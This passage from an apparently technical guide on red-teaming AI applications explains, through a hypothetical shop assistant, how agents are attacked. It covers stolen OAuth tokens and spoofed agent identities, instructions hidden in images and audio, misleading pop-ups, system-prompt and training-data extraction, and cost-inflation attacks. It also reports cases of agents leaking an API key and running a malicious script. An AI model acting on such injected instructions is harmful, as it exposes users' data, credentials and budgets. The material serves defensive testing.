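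The task's permissions are the hardest to write down. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to give an agent the fewest permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. Handling a complaint about a kettle takes only a few permissions, but an office assistant that answers any question may need access to almost everything its user can read. In EchoLeak, the employee was entitled to see the confidential files, so only a narrow limit on the task would have kept them out of the reply. The rule also can't stop a thief who has Ana's password, although it restricts the thief to Ana's orders.

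### Trust between agents

Inter-agent trust escalation is one of the failure modes Microsoft added to its taxonomy in 2026. A compromised agent claims a false identity or more permissions than it has, and the orchestrator, the agent that assigns tasks, accepts the claim without checking it. Suppose the shop adds a coordinating agent that releases large refunds when a supervisor agent approves them. An attacker who has taken over a parcel-tracking agent could make it claim to be the supervisor. Microsoft compares this to the confused deputy problem, with natural language in place of system calls.

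Microsoft recommends giving each agent a credential that others can verify cryptographically, and having orchestrators reject any role that an agent merely claims. A valid credential proves which agent sent a message, but not that the message is right. If a hostile email has misled the real supervisor agent, that agent's approval will still pass the check. The evidence for this failure mode is also thin, since Microsoft describes how often its red team exploited several others but not this one.

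### Stolen tokens

In August 2025, attackers stole tokens from Drift, an AI chatbot, without manipulating a model. Companies put Drift on their websites to turn visitors into sales leads, and it held OAuth tokens for their accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales records. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports that the attackers got into the GitHub account of Drift's owner, Salesloft, between March and June. They then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how they got into the GitHub account.

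Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that Google's investigators then saw the attackers export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, from 8 August until at least 18 August, and search it for more passwords and keys. The attackers also read email in a few Google accounts connected to Drift. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. Larsen told reporters that the theft had potentially affected more than 700 organisations, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*.

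Salesforce itself had no flaw for the attackers to exploit, and a red team that tested only Drift's conversations would have found nothing. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the attackers also took tokens for Slack, Microsoft Azure, OpenAI and other services. It cites the security specialist Joshua Wright, who uses the term "authorization sprawl" for the way attackers move between systems with legitimate tokens. These attacks often go unnoticed because they use only access that a real user already has.

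A similar theft affected the web-hosting company Vercel in April 2026 (Vercel, 2026). An employee had used Context.ai, a small supplier's AI tool. An attacker broke into Context.ai, then took over the employee's Google account and their Vercel account. From there the attacker reached some customers' environment variables, which are settings that often include passwords and keys. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Context.ai as saying that the attacker appears to have used a stolen OAuth token, and reports that the employee had granted the tool "Allow All" permissions. With narrower permissions, the same token would have given the attacker much less access. Vercel does not describe any manipulation of a model in its report of the incident.

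Help Net Security's *The modern attack chain* (2026), an opinion piece by a security vendor, compares the Vercel case with a breach at Composio that also started from a stolen token. It notes that these tokens survive a password reset, and that an attacker who uses one to read email and files and then move on to other systems is doing what many AI agents do every day. Defenders therefore can't rely on that pattern alone to identify an attacker.

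### Failed login checks

In two other cases from 2026, the attackers did talk to an AI system, but they succeeded mainly because a check had failed. A researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran agents on a public server behind a Google login (METR, 2026). A bug silently switched the login off. In March, a stranger found the server, asked an agent for the API key it used to reach its model, and got it. Over three weeks, the stranger used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because it was used to heavy traffic and the key had no spending limit.

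METR does not mention the stranger using any trick beyond asking. The agent's compliance mattered, but once the login had failed, the agent could not tell the stranger from the researcher. The researcher had no access to METR's sensitive data, so the damage was limited to the credits. Such keys are also becoming more attractive to thieves. According to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*, thieves now search the configuration files of AI development tools, and the average advertised price of a stolen AI account more than doubled during 2026.

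The second case concerns an AI-assisted tool that helps people who are locked out of Instagram. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that attackers asked the assistant to link a new email address to somebody else's account, which let them reset the password. They briefly defaced the account of the Obama White House, among others. A researcher quoted in the article compares the risk to fraudsters talking human support staff into granting access.

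Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026) instead attributes the breach to a bug in separate code. The tool worked as intended, but the bug meant that the system didn't check whether the email address belonged to the account. The two explanations could both be true, since attackers don't need to persuade a model if nothing checks their request. Accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code sent by text message, were safe. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected, a start date of 17 April and a discovery date of 31 May. Meta calls its count for Nebraska an upper bound, because some of the logins may have been by the accounts' owners.

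IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents' security flaws* describes an experiment in which a team from the identity company Okta played a thief who had taken over an OpenClaw user's messaging account. The agent treated anyone who wrote from that account as its owner, but it could still refuse risky actions, so the team had to persuade it to reveal an OAuth token. A more resistant model might have protected the token, but it would have made no difference to Drift or Vercel.

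### Standards for agent identity

NIST's work on agent identity is at an early stage. In their draft, Booth and colleagues propose a project to show how companies can apply existing standards to agents. They ask for comments on basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for only one task. Galluzzo (2026) reports more than 600 formal responses in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project was still only planned in November 2026.

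Each standard on NIST's list covers part of the problem. OpenID Connect handles logins, and OAuth lets one application get permission to use another. SPIFFE gives running programs cryptographic identities. SCIM automates the creation and removal of accounts, which would help a company withdraw access from an agent it no longer uses. Next Generation Access Control expresses access rules, including delegated permissions, in a form that programs can enforce. The project would cover agents inside a company, where the company can control what they reach, but not agents from untrusted outside sources, so the shop would get little help with a supplier's agent.

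MCP relies on OAuth for permissions, and Identra reports that the June 2025 version of MCP tightened the rules. An application must now name the server it wants a token for, so a token for the parcel tracker doesn't work at the payment service. Servers also may not forward the tokens they receive to other services. Both rules make it harder to turn a server into a confused deputy. They don't stop someone from stealing a token and using it where it is valid, as happened with Drift.

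OWASP has proposed a naming service for agents, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that the internet company GoDaddy already runs it in production.

### "I am the manager"

Suppose a customer types "I am the manager" into the shop's chat and asks for a refund above the limit. If only the model judges the claim, there is no identity check for the customer to defeat, so this is an instruction attack and a form of social engineering.

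The claim becomes an identity attack if it defeats or bypasses a credential check. For example, the shop might require a manager's login for large refunds, but a bug might skip that check for requests made through the assistant. The Instagram case belongs here because the system should have compared the email address with the one on file. The METR case also belongs here because a login existed but had stopped working.

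Some attacks combine an instruction step with an identity step. For example, a customer's false claim might persuade the model to call a tool that marks the customer as a manager, which is the instruction step. The payment service then checks the customer's role, finds "manager" and pays, which is the identity step. Training the model to resist false claims might prevent the first step, while taking roles only from the staff login prevents both.

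### Changing the person, not the request

To test for identity attacks, a red team keeps the request fixed and varies the user, the role and the session. For example, the team might ask for the delivery address of order 5121, which belongs to Ben, in every test.

| User | Role | Session | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Customer | Logged in | Address |
| Ana | Customer | Logged in | Refusal |
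| Ben | Customer | Expired | Refusal |
| Carla | Support staff | Logged in | Address |
| Carla, after a transfer | Marketing staff | Logged in | Refusal |

Ana's row differs from Ben's first row only in the user. Ben's two rows differ only in the session, and Carla's two rows differ only in the role, so a wrong result points to the check that failed. The rows that should return the address are also needed, because an assistant that refuses everyone would pass the other three.

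The team should repeat each row several times in different words. A check in the order system gives the same result however Ana phrases the request. If the assistant refuses four times and gives her Ben's address the fifth time, the model has been making the decision. The team can confirm this by sending the lookup directly to the order system with the credentials the assistant uses in Ana's session. If the system returns Ben's address, the assistant's earlier refusals depended on the model alone.

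Sessions are worth testing with their own variations, since a stolen token can keep working after the event that should have ended it. The team can copy a test customer's token, change the password and try the token again. It can also withdraw the parcel-tracking plugin's access and check whether the plugin's next request still works. In each case, the order system's log should name both the customer and the assistant so that the shop can tell afterwards whose authority the assistant used.

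## Multimodal attacks

A multimodal attack uses an image, sound, video or screen that the model interprets differently from people or text filters. For example, a photo of a kettle may contain faint writing that staff overlook but the model reads.

Some of these attacks put words into a picture or recording. Others slightly change the pixels or sound without adding any words a person could read or hear. Agents that operate a computer also face misleading screens.

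### How pictures and sound enter the context

A language model calculates with lists of numbers. The software looks up a list for each token of text. An image encoder typically cuts a photo into patches and computes a list for each patch. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how 13 audio models do the same with sound. Three match the sound to a fixed vocabulary of audio tokens, nine convert it directly into lists like those for words, and one does both. The model then processes words and sound together, so a command in a voice message can affect the reply much as a typed one does.

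A text filter doesn't receive the photo or the recording. The shop can extract the words and send them through the filter, but this doesn't help against changes to either one that contain no words. Safety training may have a similar gap, because a model that has learned to refuse a typed request may not refuse the same request in a picture. The gap can also help the defender. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models get less training in following instructions from images, and so may treat writing there as content to describe.

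People and models may also receive different versions of an image. Applications often shrink large photos before passing them to the model. Shrinking blends neighbouring pixels, so a pattern that nobody notices at full size can become legible in the smaller copy. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 demonstration of this by the security company Trail of Bits. It also cites a demonstration from the same year that used faint text in screenshots processed by the Comet browser. Microsoft lists further hiding places on web pages: text too small for people to read and elements outside the visible part of the screen.

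### Readable words in images

Chen, Tsai and colleagues tested six models on images of documents. The user asked an ordinary question about each document, and the attacker could only add a line of text at the top of the image. In one set of 100 tests, the attacker wanted the model to reveal a private detail from the system prompt, which included an instruction not to reveal it. In another, the attacker wanted the model to make a tool call with exactly the right name and arguments. The attacker had no access to the models' weights, but an attacking program received each reply and could try up to 1,600 versions of the line per test.

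| Model | Private detail revealed, adapted text | Exact tool call, goal in plain words | Exact tool call, adapted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 9% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 18% | 85% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 100% | 24% | 96% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 82% | 1% | 85% |

The plain wording came from an earlier attack method and described what the attacker wanted. The adapted texts used output coercion, the class of construction that dictates the form of the reply. Even these worked in only 4% of tool-call tests on Claude Opus 4.7 and 6% on GPT-5.5 before the program began to adapt them. A red team that tried one image per scenario would therefore have found less than a seventh of the vulnerabilities that a persistent attacker found.

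Images tuned successfully against Claude Opus 4.7 also worked on other closed models, producing the tool call in 20% of tests on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both rates are a little under half of what the attacker achieved by tuning images on those models directly.

An image can also make a typed attack stronger. Chen, Tsai and colleagues simulated an OpenClaw agent in a public chat channel and tried to make it overwrite its own configuration files. Typed messages alone never succeeded against GPT-5.5 and succeeded in 32% of tests against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adding an image raised the success rates to 90% and 100%, respectively. The researchers then used one of the images to make a real OpenClaw agent download and run a malicious script. A team that tested only typed messages would have concluded that the agent was safe with GPT-5.5.

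### Changes without a message

In a perturbation attack, the attacker makes many small changes to an image or recording that together push the model towards a chosen output. The attacker usually needs the model's weights to calculate which changes will work. Images and sound suit this method because a pixel's brightness can change by a tiny amount, while a word can only be replaced by another word. The audio experiments support this explanation. SpeechGPT, which represents sound with only 1,000 distinct tokens, misbehaved as the attacker intended in 15% to 42% of tests, depending on the goal, while the other 12 models averaged more than 90%.

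Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, altered a single product photo or profile picture on a web page, changing each colour value by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. The agents received a screenshot and a list of labelled items, and replied with the label of the item to click. They chose the attacker's item in 91.9% of cases on average, but never chose it when the image was unaltered. With one agent, SeeAct, 86.9% of the tasks ended in the attacker's purchase, booking or hire.

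When the altered item was unrelated to the user's request, the agents chose it only 1.8% to 3.0% of the time, so a tester who asked for a toaster when the altered photo showed a kettle would probably miss the attack.

Chen, Wang and colleagues altered 15-second audio clips to make the model refuse to work, give false information or send someone's calendar entries by email, among other goals. They did this without knowing what the user would ask about the clips. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the goal. The changes resembled a slight echo. The researchers call them imperceptible, but they relied on computed measures of sound quality and did not test human listeners. The measures also compared each altered clip with a copy that already had a natural echo, so a listener who knew the original might notice more.

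### Whether perturbations reach closed models

Perturbations transfer well between closely related models but poorly between unrelated ones. Han and colleagues found success rates of 81% to 94% when they moved an image to another version or variant of the same model, but 4.5% to 24% when they moved it to a different model family. All of these models were open and most were fairly old.

Some of the altered audio clips also worked on commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral, with success rates of 53% to 98% on Microsoft's agent and 52% to 97% on the smaller of two Mistral agents. However, Chen, Wang and colleagues had tuned the clips on published versions of the same models and tested only clips that had worked on those versions. On Mistral's larger agent, which shares the sound-processing part but has a different language model, the rates fell to between 14% and 65%.

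Image attacks have been much less successful on fully closed models. Chen, Tsai and colleagues tried three perturbation methods on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two never succeeded, even with no limit on how much they could change the image, and the third succeeded in at most 10% of tests. This may be partly because an exact tool call is a much longer output than the label of an item to click.

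An organization that uses an open model, or a hosted version of one, has good reason to test perturbations. For closed models, current evidence suggests that testing readable text in images is more urgent.

### Misleading screens

A computer-use agent works from screenshots and chooses where to click. A browser-use agent also gets a list of the page's buttons and fields. An attacker who controls an advertisement or pop-up can mislead either kind.

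*VPI-Bench* (2025) provides an early baseline for closed models. On pages imitating Amazon, its attacks succeeded in 4.4% of cases against a computer-use agent running Claude Sonnet 3.5 and in 31.7% against one running the newer Sonnet 3.7. When the attacks arrived in messages and emails, the rates for both models often exceeded 40%.

Those attacks stated the harmful task openly on the screen. Zhang and colleagues instead used ordinary-looking notices, such as one saying the user's session had expired. The notice's button led to a page or file under the attacker's control, but its destination appeared only in the page's code, not in the screenshot. Without any defence, agents running the open model Qwen3-VL-8B completed the harmful action (downloading a file, typing into a fake login page or granting a permission) in 89.3% of browser-use runs and 92.0% of computer-use runs. Existing defences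 gave little protection once the attacker adapted to them. The attacks also transferred to two other open models, but the study included no closed ones.

A detector trained on these pages stopped every attack that used the original notices, but it also flagged 38.9% of harmless notices for computer-use agents and 76.7% for browser-use agents. These errors are unsurprising because a real login notice and a false one can look identical. The screenshot does not show where the button leads, but a program can check that before the click.

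These pop-ups are hard to classify as multimodal, because a person looking at the same screen might be fooled too. The step is multimodal if the filter checks the page's text and the pop-up exists only as an image, since the filter then misses what the agent reads. If the filter examines the same screenshot as the agent and misjudges it, the step belongs to the instruction category.

### Whether the medium makes a category

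Published schemes classify these attacks differently. Damianakis and Psounis treat the medium as part of delivery, so PIAtlas puts an instruction in a photo or recording in the same class as a typed one and leaves out perturbations. OWASP's 2026 list has no entry specific to images or sound, so instructions hidden in them fit best under prompt injection. Microsoft's taxonomy has a separate entry for visual attacks on computer-use agents, which Microsoft says had no meaningful precedent in the first version.

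| Scheme | Where the medium goes | Effect on a test plan |
|---|---|---|
| PIAtlas | Delivery | The team can try each construction in every medium, but needs another list for perturbations |
| OWASP LLM Top 10 | No separate entry; prompt injection fits best | The team can mark the entry as tested after trying typed text alone |
| Microsoft | Separate entry for computer-use agents | Those agents get visual tests, but a photo or voice message sent to a support assistant may get none |

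The case for treating the medium as just a means of delivery is strongest when an image contains readable words, because once a filter also checks text in images, only an ordinary instruction attack remains. Iyer and colleagues similarly separate two mechanisms in an image containing a request for the system prompt. The image gets the request past the text filter, and the model then fails to distinguish the image's authority from the operator's.

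But a test result in one medium is weak evidence about another, as the OpenClaw experiment showed. Perturbations are a bigger problem for this view because they have no wording to classify. It therefore makes sense for test planners to keep a multimodal category and also record the medium as part of the entry point. The team can then see, for example, that it has tested photos but not voice messages.

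### One label for 126 attacks

An image category that is too broad also causes problems. In the taxonomy by Iyer and colleagues, the leaf for altered images contains 126 attacks, the most of any leaf they identify as a catch-all. The papers presented 40 of these attacks as new.

Iyer and colleagues recommend splitting the leaf into gradient-based attacks, diffusion attacks, adversarial patches and typography. Gradient-based attacks use the model's internals to calculate changes to the picture, and diffusion attacks use an image generator. A patch confines the change to one area of the picture. Typography uses written words, so the leaf contains both readable instructions and changes that nobody can read. A team could print one sentence on a photo and mark the leaf as tested without ever trying a perturbation.

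The team would also lose information about who could carry out the attack. In the experiments by Chen, Tsai and colleagues, written words worked on closed models for an attacker who could only send images and read replies. An attacker using perturbations mostly needs the weights of the target or a closely related model. A single success rate for the whole leaf would average these two situations and be inaccurate for both.

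The recommended split would help, but its categories overlap. "Gradient-based" and "diffusion" describe how the attacker made the image, while "patch" and "typography" describe what it contains, so a patch calculated from gradients is both "gradient-based" and "patch". For a test plan, it would be more useful to record whether a person can read the message and whether the attacker needs the model's weights.

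### Comparing what each party received

To test the kettle photo, the shop's red team should save the file the customer sent, whatever the filter received, and the final image after resizing. If the words are legible only in the final image, staff who review the original file can't be expected to notice them. For a voice message, the team should save the recording, any transcript that went to the filter, and the audio that reached the model.

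A control image helps explain a failed attack. The tester replaces the hostile sentence with a harmless one of the same size in the same place, then asks the model to read it. If the model can't, the attack may have failed only because the text was illegible. The tester can also type the hostile sentence into the chat to find out whether using an image made a difference.

Zhang and colleagues separately record whether a computer-use agent reached the attacker's page, interacted with it, and completed the harmful action. In tests with unadapted attacks, one detector let the agent reach the page in 76.7% of runs but stopped it before it did anything there. Counting only harmful actions would not have shown how close those attacks came to succeeding.

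## Disclosure and availability attacks

Unlike the other six categories, disclosure and availability are defined by the harm an attack causes, and attackers can cause either harm in many ways. For example, a customer's address can leak through a malicious plugin, a stolen password or a prompt injection in an email.

The grid of targets and techniques by Iyer and colleagues lists information theft under four of the six techniques and service disruption under five, but these two targets together have only 62 of the 507 leaves, while getting around safety training has 377. A team that chose its tests from a list of techniques would therefore mostly try jailbreaks and might never check usage costs. Public benchmarks would not correct this because they don't test availability. A list of techniques also omits the flood of ordinary questions that uses up the shop's budget without any special technique.

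### What can leak

The repair for a disclosure depends on where the information was before it leaked.

| What leaks | Where it was | Who is harmed | What confirms the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden context | In the context, out of the user's sight | The shop | The reply matches the system prompt, tool definitions or policy text on file |
| Other users' data | In records, shared documents or memory | Another customer | A detail that exists only in an invented customer's record appears in someone else's session |
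| Training data | In the model's parameters | The people the text describes or belongs to | The reply reproduces training text that was not in the context |
| The model itself | On the developer's servers | The model's developer | The attacker's copy or calculated values match the original |

A model can invent a plausible system prompt or address, so a convincing reply isn't evidence of a leak until the tester finds the original. This is why the comparisons in the last column matter.

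Other users' data can leak through wrong permissions or through data stores that customers share. SC Media notes that such leaks can happen even when the login controls work. Suppose the shop indexes old complaints to help its assistant answer new ones. Ana asks about a faulty kettle, the search finds Ben's complaint about the same model, and the reply mentions his street. Ana never asked for Ben's record, so a test that only requests other people's orders would miss this leak.

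### Why hidden context matters

In 2026, OWASP widened the system prompt leakage entry from its 2025 list to hidden context exposure, because attackers may be able to extract the rest of the context too. Invicti explains that the old name suggested a small problem, in which an attacker learns only the application's instructions.

The new entry treats exposure mainly as a way to strengthen other attacks. Someone who knows the shop's refund rules can write a complaint that fits them, and someone who knows the refund tool's name and arguments has a specific target. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a page from a security training company, describes a support chatbot whose system prompt contains the code for premium customers. An attacker who extracts the code can pose as one of them. The more serious fault is that the application accepts the code as proof of status.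 A leak's severity ranges from negligible, if the prompt only asks for a polite tone, to critical, if it contains a working password.

Microsoft added a similar failure mode, capability and architecture disclosure, after its red team found that many of its most damaging attacks depended on first learning how the system worked. The team could often learn this just by asking. Microsoft considers a leaked prompt mostly an embarrassment for a simple chatbot, but an agent's hidden context describes its tools, its memory and when it needs human approval, so an attacker who has it no longer needs to guess what the agent can do.

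Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, reports a similar pattern from the security company Akamai's research on more than 170 assistants. An assistant may refuse a direct request for sensitive data and still describe its tools and knowledge sources. Neither company reports how often this happens, and Akamai is about to sell a detector for this kind of probing. Vassilev and colleagues cite an older study in which a small set of fixed questions extracted more than 60% of the prompts from some models.

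OWASP advises assuming that attackers can find hidden context, so it is unclear whether a leaked prompt counts as a finding. The shop's red team can settle this by running its other tests twice, giving the testers the prompt and tool definitions only the second time. If the success rates are the same, the leak does the shop little harm. If the attacks work much better the second time, the shop has been relying on secrecy and needs a stronger control.

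### Training data and copies of the model

In training-data extraction, an attacker gets a model to reproduce parts of its training data that it has memorised. An attacker who supplies the beginning of a memorised passage may get the rest. Vassilev and colleagues cite researchers who gave models a single sentence from a New York Times article and recovered further fragments from the models' continuations. Attackers can extract more when they already know more, and larger models are more susceptible. If the shop fine-tunes a model on old support conversations, a customer's name and the first line of their complaint might be enough to recover the next line.

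Membership inference asks only whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacker already has the record, but its presence can be revealing, for example if the model was trained on patients with a rare disease. A simple method uses the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts a text. For a text of n tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/n) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ]

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Training reduces the loss on the training texts, so the attacker guesses that a text was among them if its loss is below a threshold, such as the average for training examples. This can go wrong with a stock apology, which any model predicts well. More careful methods estimate what the loss would be with and without the record, which used to mean training up to thousands of comparison models. Vassilev and colleagues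 describe a newer method that needs only one.

Model extraction uses queries to learn a model's architecture or parameters, or to build a copy that behaves like it. Using only queries, one experiment recovered the width of the internal vectors and the final layer of commercial language models, which is far less than a working copy would need. A fuller copy would also help with other attacks, such as image perturbations, which usually require the model's weights. OWASP puts model extraction under unbounded consumption, but this section treats it as disclosure because the attacker ends up with the model.

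These results date from before March 2025, so they show that the attacks are possible but not how much current models leak. Differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any single record, reduces the first two risks but somewhat lowers accuracy. It doesn't prevent model extraction because it protects the training data, not the model.

### How a cheap request becomes expensive

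Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *ThinkTrap* that cost, time and memory grow roughly in proportion to output length, because a model runs once for every token it produces. A 20-token question that is cheap to send can therefore be very expensive to answer.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and providers charge for these tokens but often hide them. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) note that providers hide them partly to stop others from using the reasoning to copy the model. Hiding the tokens protects against disclosure but also makes a cost attack harder to notice.

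Agents add to the cost because their software calls the model again after each tool result. If the context starts with c tokens and every result adds t, then n calls to the model read a total of

nc + t × n(n − 1) / 2

tokens. With a starting context of 5,000 tokens and 500 more per result, 10 calls read 72,500 tokens and 100 calls read 2,975,000. Ten times as many calls therefore mean 41 times as much reading. Discounts for text that the model has already processed reduce the bill, but an attack that keeps an agent calling tools can still be much more expensive than the number of calls suggests.

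### Long reasoning and a correct answer

OverThink is an indirect injection in which the attacker plants an unrelated puzzle in a page or document that the application retrieves, along with a reason for the model to solve it. The model works through the puzzle in its hidden reasoning and then answers the user's question as usual. The attack works best with puzzles that have many small steps the model can check. Three reasoning models used an average of 21,080 tokens on a Sudoku but 8,923 on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, so a puzzle's difficulty for people is a poor guide to how many tokens a model will use on it.

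Kumar and colleagues tested nine models. The largest increase, 46-fold, was for OpenAI's o1 on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. The table gives o1's average number of reasoning tokens per question.

| Questions | Without the attack | With the attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 46 times |
| FreshQA, general facts | 570 | 7,150 | 13 times |
| Object placement | 720 | 7,320 | 10 times |
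| Team allocation | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6 times |
| Murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6 times |

The attack added about 6,400 to 7,300 tokens in every row. SQuAD has the largest multiple because its questions normally require little reasoning. The shop's assistant mostly answers easy questions, so its multiple could be high too.

Suppose the shop handles 10,000 requests at an invented price of one cent each, for a total of $100. If reasoning tokens made up the whole bill, using 46 times as many would raise it to $4,600. But the shop also pays for the text the model reads and for the visible answer. If an output token costs four times as much as an input token, o1's full token counts imply a bill about 33 times as large for SQuAD, or $3,300. For FreshQA, where the model reads a long article with each question, the bill would be only 3.7 times as large, or $370.

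Newer models don't seem to resist the attack better. On FreshQA, o3-mini used 2,180 reasoning tokens under attack and GPT-5 used 3,610. At the prices Kumar and colleagues give, the reasoning for one attacked question cost about 1.0 cent with o3-mini and 3.6 cents with GPT-5. Claude 3.7 used 1,710 tokens, and Claude Fable 5 used about 3,900.

The attack also works on coding agents. Puzzles in skill files made OpenCode, running Kimi K2.6, use 12.7 times as many reasoning tokens. Claude Code used only 2.8 times as many, but its visible output rose from 2,495 to 10,545 tokens because it wrote extra files to solve the puzzle. A team that counted only hidden reasoning would have missed most of those extra tokens. All the agents' work still passed its tests.

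Three commercial or open-source filters flagged none of the attacks, probably because a puzzle contains nothing forbidden. In a small test, having another model rewrite the retrieved text before use reduced reasoning to 0.5–1.5 times the normal amount, but accuracy fell from 60% to 40–50%.

### Slowing the service for everyone

In ThinkTrap, the attacker is a user who sends the compute-heavy requests directly. A program searches for short prompts that produce very long outputs, guided only by the length of each reply. Li and colleagues found prompts that made eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, produce at least 4,096 tokens. The search cost between $0.02 and $0.44 in the examples they give. Most prompts tuned to one model failed on unrelated models, so a team should repeat the search after changing models.

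Li and colleagues used private servers to test the effect on other users, and did not try to slow any commercial service. On a server with 16 Ascend processors, five requests a minute increased response times by up to 100 times and cut throughput to as little as 1% of normal. A large provider could easily absorb five such requests a minute, so the result matters most to organisations that run a model on their own hardware.

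A second test shows why limits on the number of requests are not enough. The researchers ran DeepSeek Llama 8B on four consumer graphics cards and sent ten requests a minute, each of which took about four minutes to process. The average number of requests running at once is the arrival rate multiplied by the processing time, so about 10 × 4 = 40 were running at once. If ordinary requests that take six seconds arrived at the same rate, an average of only one would be running at a time. Each running request occupies memory, and after about 80 attack prompts the server ran out of memory and began to fail.

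Limiting the length of replies kept the server stable only when the limit was 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. At 1,024 tokens, the server slowed almost as much as with no limit. A fairer scheduler worked better. It paused each request after a fixed number of tokens and moved it behind the others in the queue. This kept the server running against a single attacker, but it slowed legitimate requests that needed long answers, and several attackers together could still fill the queue.

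### What to measure instead of success

Attack success rate is a poor metric for availability attacks because they have no natural definition of success. In OverThink, the customer gets the right answer, so a grader that checks only the answer or the payment log would miss the attack. The team could count any request above twice the normal cost as a success, but then an application whose costs triple would have the same rate as one whose costs rise 46-fold.

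The shop's red team should instead measure each request with and without the attack:

- tokens read, hidden reasoning tokens and visible output tokens, including those from every tool step
- time until the first token appears and until the reply is complete
- the total price, including paid tools

Reports should give the increase both as a multiple and as an amount, because a large multiple of a tiny amount may not matter. They should also list the requests that used the most resources, since an average can hide a single hour-long run. The team can measure the effect on other customers by sending ordinary requests during the attack and timing the replies.

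The attacker's own cost determines whether the attack is worth repeating. Invicti reports that OWASP's 2026 list now describes unbounded consumption in terms of this asymmetry, instead of denial of service alone. A simple measure is

damage per dollar = n × (cost with attack − normal cost) / attacker's total cost

where n is the number of affected requests. In the example with invented prices, each of 10,000 requests costs 45 cents more, so the damage is $4,500. If the attacker spent $5 on preparing the puzzle, every dollar spent caused $900 of damage. An OverThink attacker needs to plant the text only once, because honest customers then trigger it. A ThinkTrap attacker has to keep sending requests, and pays for them unless the service is free.

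OWASP recommends limits on tokens as well as requests, and caps on spending. A spending cap prevents what OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* calls denial of wallet, in which an attacker runs up the victim's usage charges. But if the whole shop shares one cap, an attacker who uses it up shuts down the assistant for everyone. The team should therefore test what happens when the application reaches its limits, and whether one customer can use up another's share.

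### Expensive for honest reasons

Suppose a café owner receives a crate of 40 broken cups, attaches a photo of each and asks which ones qualify for a refund. Answering costs 46 cents, the same as a request in which an attacker has planted a puzzle. A tester can tell the two apart by removing the suspicious material and asking again. Removing the puzzle cuts the cost to a cent without changing the answer, so the extra work was useless to the customer, whereas the assistant can't answer the café owner without the photos.

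A model can also do useless work without an attacker causing it. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) cites research showing that reasoning models tend to keep repeating the same reasoning when a question lacks a necessary fact, instead of saying that they can't answer. A customer could trigger this by accident by asking whether "the other one" also qualifies without naming an order. As with an agent's drift, the team should leave accidental cases out of the attack results, but the shop still needs to fix the problem, since an attacker could ask the same question on purpose.

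The removal test doesn't work for a flood of ordinary questions, because each one looks like a genuine request and gets a useful answer. Only the total per customer is unusual, and an honest café owner may ask just as many. The shop can set a token budget for each customer and refer anyone who exceeds it to staff, which limits the cost without requiring the assistant to judge the customer's motives.

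## Measuring coverage

Coverage is the number of cells or techniques that meet some condition, divided by the total number on a list. Researchers use at least three different conditions for coverage, so two figures for the same application can differ widely even when both are correct.

### Three figures under one name

Suppose the shop's red team draws up a matrix of five entry points (chat, email, photo, help article and plugin) and four effects (leaked data, an improper refund, a false answer and excess cost). The matrix has 20 cells, each pairing an entry point with an effect, such as an improper refund by email. The team has test cases for 15 cells but only has time to run them in 12. At least one attack works in 3 of those 12. The names in the table are working terms.

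| Figure | What it counts | At the shop | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available coverage | Cells for which a test exists | 15 of 20 (75%) | Choosing or building test sets |
| Tested coverage | Cells in which the team tried an attack, whatever the result | 12 of 20 (60%) | Finding what nobody has looked at |
| Successful coverage | Cells in which at least one attack worked | 3 of 20 (15%) | Comparing attackers on one target; collecting varied attacks to train against |

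If the shop repairs all three weaknesses and the team repeats its tests, successful coverage falls to zero while tested coverage stays at 60%. Successful coverage can't replace tested coverage, because it is zero both for a perfectly robust application, however thorough the testing, and for one that nobody has tested.

Published results that count only successful attacks can be misread as showing gaps in testing. Damianakis and Psounis report that AutoPI, their automated attacker, found working injections for 31 of PIAtlas's 34 techniques against Qwen3.6-35B but only 9 against Claude Haiku 5.5, under a somewhat stricter counting rule. The low figure mostly reflects a model that is hard to break, not neglect of the other 25 techniques. AutoPI stops early only when an attack works, so it made more attempts per scenario on Haiku than on Qwen.

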